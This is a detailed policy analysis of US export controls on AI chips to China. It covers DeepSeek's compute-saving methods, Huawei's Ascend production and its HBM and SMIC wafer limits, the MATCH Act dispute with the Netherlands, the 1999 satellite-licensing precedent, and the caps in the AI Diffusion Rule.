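C is the chip's arithmetic speed, B is the speed of its links, and d is the inner width of one expert. Sending a token of h numbers to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, and the expert does 6hd operations on it, so the chip does 2d operations for each byte sent. For V4-Pro, 2d is 6,144. A chip running at the H800's 8-bit peak would need links of about 322 gigabytes a second in each direction to keep up. The H800's links run at 200 and the H100's at 450. Real programs run well below the peak, so they need less. DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to increase link speed beyond the point where the links keep up with the arithmetic, and a limit on link speed does little harm to a buyer whose software has already reached that point.

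DeepSeek's account of V4's training set-up gives no chip-hours to compare with V3's. Huawei has claimed that its own chips did part of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Huawei sells those chips and gains from the association. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips without saying whether any of them were under an export ban. (The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* attributes DeepSeek's earlier models to Nvidia's H20, but DeepSeek's own papers name the H800 for V3.)

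The evidence about running the models is firmer. DeepSeek tested its latest method for overlapping traffic and calculation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the company published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that a DeepSeek release on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". It would also be bad for Nvidia, which keeps its customers partly because developers write software for its chips.

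### How much compute new ideas need

Techniques like these come from experiments that need chips, so the controls would slow the discovery of better methods if they left Chinese researchers with too few. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 pretraining innovations that went into DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The Transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all current language models are based, needed one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations because they only reorganised an existing calculation, though some of those needed many chips at once for testing.

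Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 would have been possible under each of two caps. About half would have been possible with a cap of eight H100s, and about half with a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. DeepSeek's cluster had 256 times as many chips as the eight-chip cap allows. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for it.

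The main weakness is that Barnett could count only published experiments. If a team tried ten ideas for each one that worked, and each took the same amount of compute, the team used ten times the estimate. Barnett accepts that the figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Researchers may have needed less than these figures, however, because a team with fewer chips would have run smaller trials and abandoned bad ideas sooner. V3's $5.6 million figure also leaves out unpublished experiments, so neither figure measures how much compute a laboratory needs to find out what works.

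Barnett lists other limits. The study covers the first paper on each idea but not later work to confirm it at scale. It leaves out closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that a cap would have blocked might include the most valuable ones.

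The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the operations needed grew about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware speed needed grew 2.1 times. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Controls that hardly affect research that needs eight chips could matter a good deal for research that needs 1,000, especially at universities and small companies.

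### Chinese developers and the dates of American policy

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether developers changed their behavior when Washington tightened its policy. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change. The study covers the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

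Around these events, weekly forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository among developers whom Jin and colleagues associate with China, and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. The Chinese increase equals one extra copy a week for every seven repositories. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted compute. Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on compute efficiency grew relative to American research after October 2022. The topics included model compression, more efficient fine-tuning and running models on small devices.

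Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and their methods would not support a stronger claim. They inferred a developer's country from the time of day of each fork, counting those made up to the hour of 17:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the times were in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes forks made during Europe's working day and New York's morning. One of the four events they studied, the CHIPS Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

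Other causes could have affected the results. The study compares the five weeks around each event, and DeepSeek published V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 controls. A popular new model gives developers a reason to copy related code regardless of export controls. The comparison with repositories unrelated to language models accounts for general changes in GitHub activity, but not for a surge of interest in language models.

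The finding on research is based on the number of efficiency papers rather than their share of all AI papers, so China's count could rise simply because Chinese scientists were publishing more about AI of every kind. To show a change in priorities, researchers would have to compare the number of efficiency papers with each country's total number of AI papers.

### Whether the controls caused the efficiency

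DeepSeek's papers allow a closer test, because the H800 differs from the H100 in only a few respects.

| Technique | Limit it eased | H800 compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic available to the cluster | Same speed per chip |
| Compressed attention memory | Size and speed of memory | Same |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic speed and memory | Same |
| Overlapping traffic with calculation | Links between chips | 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 |

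An American company with 2,048 H100s would have had the same memory and 8-bit speed as DeepSeek, and the same reasons to economise on both. The clearest effect of the controls is on communication between chips. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of the reduced bandwidth of these links.

The controls may also have limited how many chips DeepSeek had. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Such a limit would give DeepSeek a reason to economise on everything.

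But a limited budget would have created the same incentive to save compute. Zhao and colleagues describe giant clusters as too expensive for small teams, and they compare DeepSeek with Mistral, a start-up in France, where the controls on China do not apply. Their list of companies with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips includes two Chinese ones, Alibaba and ByteDance. The basic ideas behind DeepSeek's methods are also older than the controls. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts model called GShard by 2021, and DeepSeek's 8-bit method builds on research going back to 2017.

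The controls therefore probably explain DeepSeek's unusual effort on communication between chips, and perhaps some of its other work on efficiency. There is no similar Chinese developer with unrestricted access to H100s to compare it with, so a stronger conclusion isn't possible.

V3 also shows only what DeepSeek could do under a loose control. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and the H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the TPP of its H800 cluster.

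### Who gains from efficiency

Supporters of the controls reply that better methods help everyone. DeepSeek published its techniques and much of the code, so American developers could adopt them at once. If a new method halves the compute needed for a task, a developer with 2,000 chips can do the work that previously took 4,000, and one with 100,000 can do the work that took 200,000. The larger developer can still do 50 times as much work, but the gap between them has doubled from the equivalent of 98,000 chips to 196,000.

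Some methods are more useful on better hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens a second for one user over a standard network running at 50 gigabytes a second. The limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 tightly linked chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China without a licence. These theoretical limits suggest that a mixture of experts benefits greatly from the fast links that DeepSeek lacked.

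Efficiency gains are a greater problem for the controls if their purpose is to keep a particular capability out of China. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a developer with a ninth of the compute could match today's best model in about two years. The controls might then preserve an American lead indefinitely but delay any one dangerous capability by only about two years.

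DeepSeek's behaviour also suggests that it still needs chips despite its efficiency. Its engineers said policy was what limited their cluster, and V4-Pro used far more compute than V3. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They explain DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's chips as a trade that gives Huawei demanding users and DeepSeek hardware.

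### Open weights and prices

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to publish their models' weights. A company that keeps its model private has to serve every customer on chips it owns or rents. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies and users anywhere can run the model on their own hardware, including chips the developer could not have bought. The developer gives up some revenue but reaches far more people. Capacity seems to be tight. When DeepSeek tested V4 against two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, it left some results blank because their developers' services were too busy to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also failed on many queries, so the shortage was not limited to China.

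Outside developers can also use their own compute to improve the model. Jin and colleagues examined a public ranking of 189 official releases from American and Chinese developers and 1,792 versions that others had adapted from such models. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly equalled or beat the originals, most clearly among small models.

Users also have a reason to prefer open weights, since no foreign government can recall a model they have already downloaded. Jin and colleagues call this resilience and find the same idea in Chinese policy, which treats open source as a way to rely less on foreign technology. Scarce compute strengthens the case for openness, but it isn't the only reason for it. China's government was promoting open source before October 2022, and Meta published Llama's weights even though it had some of the world's largest clusters. A company that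 is behind its rivals may also publish simply to attract developers.

Open weights put pressure on prices because any cloud company can offer the same model. Hosts then compete mainly on speed and price, and none can charge much more than it spends on chips and electricity. DeepSeek itself charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro at launch, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Qu reports in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*. V4-Flash cost $0.28, according to The Indian Express.

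These prices are an inexact measure of efficiency. A weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish a task. DeepSeek was also seeking its first outside investment and may have accepted thin profits to win users. A chip shortage would normally push prices up, but DeepSeek can charge little because its models need little arithmetic per token and because customers it cannot serve can go to other companies that host its models.

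Closed developers can respond to cheap open models by cutting prices or by staying far enough ahead to justify higher ones. Staying ahead gives them a reason to spend more on the next training run. Competition from open models also reduces the profit on their older models, which could leave less money for work that customers do not directly pay for, such as safety testing. Chip sellers are better placed because every new company that hosts an open model needs hardware. Nvidia has joined other technology companies in arguing that American leadership in AI depends partly on widely used open models.

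### The gap with the leading models

DeepSeek estimated in 2026, based on tests it ran itself, that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. The table compares V4-Pro's score at its highest effort setting with the best score among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | V4-Pro | Best American score |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 |
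| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks at a computer's command line) | 67.9% | 75.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 57.9% | 75.6% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 38.3% | 60.9% |

The gap depends a lot on the task. V4-Pro matched the American models at contest programming but was far behind on factual recall and the hardest mathematics. On older tests that most good models pass, such as SWE Verified, models with similar scores can differ more in ability than the scores suggest. The comparison also left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, newer American models that were already on sale when DeepSeek released V4.

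Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between open and closed models narrowed from 8 percent to 1.7 percent on some benchmarks. This isn't quite the gap between Chinese and American models, because the open group includes American models such as Llama, and some Chinese models are closed. The gap between released models also understates the real one if closed developers use their models internally for months before selling them.

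None of these figures shows whether the controls work. Without the controls, a six-month gap might have been the same size or might not have existed. The gap also reflects talent, data, money and the use of American models' outputs for training. Developers keep using chips for years after buying them, so the effect of a new rule may appear only when rivals move to a later generation of chips.

Some evidence suggests that compute alone doesn't determine how far DeepSeek lags. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a lag of three to six months corresponds to having 58 to 76 percent of the leader's compute. DeepSeek's cluster of just over 2,000 chips was a far smaller fraction of the size of the largest American clusters in 2024. Unless it has since caught up in hardware, it must be making up the difference in other ways, such as better methods or learning from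 other companies' models.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or for how many users. Compute determines this as well as how good the country's best model is. If China had a model equal to America's best but only a tenth of the chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies.

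## Huawei and the growth of Chinese chipmaking

Many critics think the main flaw in a chip ban is that it sends customers to whoever makes the substitute, and DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's chips is an example. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly said that Washington forced his company to give up the Chinese market to Huawei. Huang has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales, but people who don't sell chips make it too. The argument's strength depends on how many chips Huawei can make, which in turn depends on the separate controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

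### How a ban can strengthen a rival

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls changed this. A ban takes the better product off the market. It also makes the foreign chips that remain legal look risky, since the US government could ban those next, so cautious buyers place some orders with Huawei.

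Those orders bring experience as well as money. Engineers learn from each batch of silicon wafers where defects arise, and the share of working chips (the yield) tends to rise with practice. The revenue pays for the next design. Revenue at Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer of AI chips, rose 108 percent in the first half of 2026 and profit rose 123 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

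Replacing Nvidia's software takes longer. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to rework their code to run it well on other chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

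A developer with plenty of Nvidia chips has no reason to put up with such trouble, but one without them has to find and fix the faults, and Huawei can use the results to improve both CANN and its next chips. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was helping to influence the design of Huawei's future chips. A company that has moved its code to CANN would have to pay to move it again to return to Nvidia, so Nvidia's loss of customers could outlast the ban. So far, Huawei claims only 5,270 monthly active developers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

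### The 572,000 chips

Huawei shipped an estimated 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, the most quoted measure of its rise. The figure is an outside estimate by the market research firm IDC and does not come from Huawei's accounts. Reuters saw IDC's report, and Baptista and Pan made the numbers public in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in those six months. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34 percent, and Huawei shipped about 560,000, or 28 percent, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. The growth rates in the Reuters account imply that Nvidia had about 64 percent a year earlier, so its share nearly halved. DIGITIMES incorrectly reported the 34 percent as the size of the fall.

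IDC counted chips without weighting them by speed. It did not say which Nvidia models it included, or whether it counted smuggled chips. The figures therefore can't show whether China's supply of compute rose or fell as Huawei replaced Nvidia.

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is half the H100's score, more than three times the H20's, and well above the American limit of 4,800. Huawei can therefore now offer Chinese buyers more processing speed than Nvidia can without a licence.

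### A few percent of Nvidia's output

Huawei is much further behind in total output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

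Together these chips have the peak speed of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the peak speed of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 percent of the AI compute produced by Chinese companies, which would put the national total at around 5 percent of Nvidia's output. The comparison leaves out Google's and AMD's chips, which add to the American supply.

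Even this output depends heavily on foreign parts. The 1.07 million 950-series chips, each counted as half an H100, account for about 540,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents. The rest, nearly two-fifths, comes from the older 910C. That chip uses Korean memory, and many of its processors reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo.

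Huawei can hold 28 percent of the Chinese market while producing a small fraction of what Nvidia does, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere. Critics of the controls usually cite Huawei's market share, while supporters usually cite its low production relative to Nvidia's.

### Wafers, yields and memory

Huawei relies on SMIC, the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors. The label refers to a generation of manufacturing, and lower numbers mean more densely packed transistors. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines, which is slower and more error-prone. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next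 chips.

SMIC does not publish its yields, but a simple model shows why they matter. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then

**Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)**

where a die is one piece of processor silicon. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12 percent. By this formula the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimetres, would come out at 18 percent, and the 950's, at about 400, at 35 percent. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason.

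Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the supply of these wafers as the tightest limit on China's effort to replace Nvidia.

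Memory seems to limit Huawei more than wafer supply does. A standard wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies. If only a third of them work, each wafer would supply enough for 23 chips, at two dies per chip, and a million chips a year would take about 3,600 wafers a month before packaging losses. Even the lower capacity estimate leaves room for that. Wafers may be scarcer for smaller designers such as Cambricon, which has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026 and has to compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC, as Tom's Hardware notes.

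Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. If it uses only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts:

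**Gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM**

For 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200. For 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100. Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly, but Nvidia is getting more compute out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, for over $40 billion, it would still reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total in 2028 without smuggling.

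Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. It has moved the first version of the 960 from the third quarter of 2027 to the first, according to RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Epoch assumes SMIC will remain at its current class of process until 2030, so its forecasts for China would be far too low if the country obtained better machines.

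### Beijing's own policy

China set out to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. In 2014 and 2015 the government began its largest programme to build up the industry, and CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public money so far. The government aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30 percent.

Since then the state has tried to influence buyers as well as producers. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. In late 2025 the government reportedly told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Companies that want to import Nvidia chips, even those Washington allows, have to ask Beijing for approval, and officials have encouraged them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Beijing's policies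 have therefore caused part of Nvidia's loss of market share.

Private companies are moving in the same direction. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026. Their companies planned to spend 46 percent of their AI chip budgets on Chinese products over the following year, up from 30 percent. The survey can't show how much of that shift is due to better chips, fear of new American controls or pressure from officials.

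Under Beijing's policy, a Chinese AI developer that has to buy Ascend chips gets less compute for its money, and its engineers have to spend time on CANN. The government is in effect taxing its AI developers to support its chipmakers, which makes sense only if it expects American supply to remain unreliable.

### Why machines and memory decide the argument

If the United States banned AI chip exports to China but let China buy any chipmaking machine, Huawei could expand production to fill the extra orders, and the ban would in effect subsidize Huawei.

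If the controls also cover chipmaking machines and HBM, Chinese customers still turn to Huawei, but it can't make many more chips for them, and much of the extra demand just raises prices. The price of the 950PR has risen by about 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware, and SMIC has raised its prices several times since December 2025. Huawei and SMIC can spend the additional profit on research and Chinese machines, but that buys them less capacity than the best foreign machines would.

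Controls on chipmaking machines create the same substitution problem. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS. Controls stay effective longest on the machines that are hardest to replace, and lithography is the clearest case. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines, but Epoch AI doubts that China will have such machines in production before 2030.

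Gaps in the controls also influence what Chinese engineers choose to develop. Huawei's long-term plan is to fit in more transistors without finer printing by stacking layers of processor silicon, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The controls mostly do not cover the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

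### The Match Act, the Netherlands and Japan

American controls on chipmaking machines are stricter than those of the Netherlands and Japan, the two allies that matter most in this industry. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service machines in Chinese factories known to produce advanced chips, while their American competitors Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not.

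The Match Act, one of the bills that congressional leaders have cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill, is meant to end this difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version introduced in April, gives officials 150 days to persuade allies to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If an ally refuses, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's machines. The rules would cover any machine that contains any amount of controlled American content, or chips made using American technology, so foreign toolmakers would have almost no way to design their products to avoid them.

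The April bill covered machines that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This test is meant to address substitution by withholding only what China cannot yet replace. The bill also named some machines outright, including all immersion lithography machines, the most capable deep ultraviolet type. A later draft by a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) committee requires officials who leave a listed machine or factory uncontrolled to justify it to Congress.

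Toolmakers have won some concessions. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the House dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes in silicon. Eastland reports that the version in the defence bill requires foreign companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing.

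Servicing chipmaking machines may matter more than selling new ones. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion, but yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The effect of the Match Act would therefore depend on how many service licences Washington grants.

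The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Netherlands already requires licences for some immersion machines and wants to keep deciding on them case by case. It regards the American claim to jurisdiction as a breach of its sovereignty.

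ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, and argued that the bill would speed up Chinese work on competing machines. Tokyo Electron and Nikon, which also makes immersion machines, would face the same restrictions, so Japan has a similar commercial reason to resist. American toolmakers stand to gain if their foreign rivals lose servicing work, though the bill could also cost them sales.

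Supporters of the bill reply that a control that only American firms obey shifts sales to Japanese and Dutch firms without slowing SMIC. This is hard to dispute where the foreign machines are as good as the American ones. But allies forced to comply may cooperate less on other controls and encourage their firms to rely less on American technology.

### The satellite precedent

The United States has seen such a reaction before. In 1998, Congress voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions after allegations that American companies had helped China's missile programme while working with Chinese launch providers. In March 1999, licensing passed from the Commerce Department to the State Department, and companies had to obtain thousands of separate licences. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that many people disputed the allegations and that even some strong supporters of the law thought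 Congress might have gone too far.

American manufacturers won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, and 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Satellite Today (2000). The Space Review reports that the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared American export rules. China developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Some European makers advertised their satellites as free of American controls.

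It is less certain how much of the decline the law caused. Worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so American companies were competing for less work. Seven months is also a short period in an industry where a few large contracts can change market shares. A CSIS study of the satellite rules put the American share at 63 percent for 1996 to 1998, which makes a drop to 38 percent look less dramatic. European manufacturers were also improving and might have gained market share under the old rules.

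President Obama signed a law that repealed the provision in January 2013, more than 14 years after the original vote. Customers who had moved to European or Chinese suppliers by then had no obligation to return.

The satellite rules are an imperfect comparison for controls on AI chips. They burdened sales to friendly countries as well as to China, and European companies could immediately offer a comparable product. No company beyond the reach of American rules can yet supply AI chips like Nvidia's in large numbers. The comparison fits chipmaking machines better, because Dutch and Japanese companies already compete with American ones and the Match Act would give them the same reason to avoid American parts.

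### Would China have done it anyway?

CSIS argues that the controls may be developing China's chip industry in a way that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Its best evidence comes from the market for chipmaking machines, where Chinese toolmakers made little progress from 2014 to 2021 despite state support, then gained share rapidly.

Others believe China would have replaced American chips even without the controls, while buying as many as it could in the meantime. Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the first AI chip controls. If they are right, every Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's compute and does little to slow Huawei. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes industry observers who call substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Global Times is a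 Chinese state newspaper, and Beijing benefits if Washington concludes that controls are pointless.

The timing alone does not show that the 2022 export controls caused Chinese chipmaking to grow. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so both companies already faced controls before 2022. SMIC also did badly at first under the new rules. Its factories ran at 68 percent of capacity in early 2023, and its profit fell by more than 60 percent that year. Capacity use reached 93.7 percent only in the second quarter of 2026, during a worldwide AI boom in which TSMC was reportedly raising prices too. SMIC attributed most of that quarter's surge to power-management chips and other parts used alongside AI processors, which weakens the claim by Tom's Hardware that export controls were the main cause.

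The case for selling chips to China to weaken Huawei may be stronger in a few years than it is now. As long as a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output, letting Nvidia sell more in China would mainly lower Huawei's prices and profits, and Huawei would probably still sell nearly everything it made. Once Chinese-made HBM is plentiful, perhaps towards 2030, Nvidia's sales could displace Huawei's.

Researchers could help separate the two accounts by comparing products that the controls cover with similar ones that they don't. If Chinese suppliers gained share equally fast in both, state policy and a maturing industry would be the more likely cause. CSIS finds the shift to Chinese suppliers most visible in older types of chip, which Washington has mostly not restricted, though some buyers switched because they feared that it would restrict those chips next. Investment plans that SMIC, CXMT and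 Huawei drew up before 2019 would show how much of today's capacity they already intended to build.

The most direct way to test whether Huawei's market share depends on American or Chinese restrictions would be to see which chips Chinese companies buy when they are free to choose. Beijing's import approvals make such purchases hard to observe, but black-market prices offer partial evidence. If buyers pay far more for a smuggled Nvidia chip than for the same amount of compute from Huawei, Huawei's share still depends on those restrictions.

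## The AI Diffusion Rule: chips for other countries in return for security

Until 2025, the United States controlled AI chips mainly to keep them out of China. That January, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries buy a fixed amount of compute, and far more if the companies running their data centres met American security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before exporters had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. It is still the clearest case of a chip control that offered companies a reward for spending on security.

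### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have required exporters to get permission to send a powerful AI chip, such as the H100, to any country. The terms depended on where the chip was going and where the buyer had its headquarters.

| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No cap; buyers based in these countries sign a one-time certification |
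| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Approval presumed up to a national cap, refusal above it |
| Embargoed countries | China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

The allied list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

The White House (2025) wanted the world's AI to run on American technology without the most advanced training moving abroad. It also wanted to stop smuggling. If controls apply only to China, chips could still be smuggled there through any other country. Capping how many chips each of those countries may buy limits how many can be smuggled onward, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never catches a smuggler.

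### The national cap in H100s

BIS set the cap for each middle-group country at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for the years 2025 to 2027 together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap comes to

**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

The White House rounded this to 50,000. India and Malta had the same cap, despite their difference in size. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, countries would have been allowed fewer chips as chips became faster. The same allowance covers about 14,100 of Nvidia's B300s, which have a TPP of 56,000 each.

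The table converts the rule's other allowances in the same way.

| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap after a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

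Small orders did not count towards the cap. BIS meant this exemption for universities, hospitals and similar buyers, but 30 unrelated companies ordering 1,700 H100s each would have received more than the national allowance. A company could not get around its limit by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS counted a parent company and everything it owned as one buyer. Exporters relied on a signed statement from each buyer that it had not used up its limit.

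The cap also counted only chips in the upper performance tier, so a middle-group country could have bought any number of H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the thresholds.

### The price of a larger allowance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long run a programme for "validated end users", foreign companies that it approves in advance so that their suppliers do not need a separate licence for every shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in October of that year. The Diffusion Rule then created two kinds of approval.

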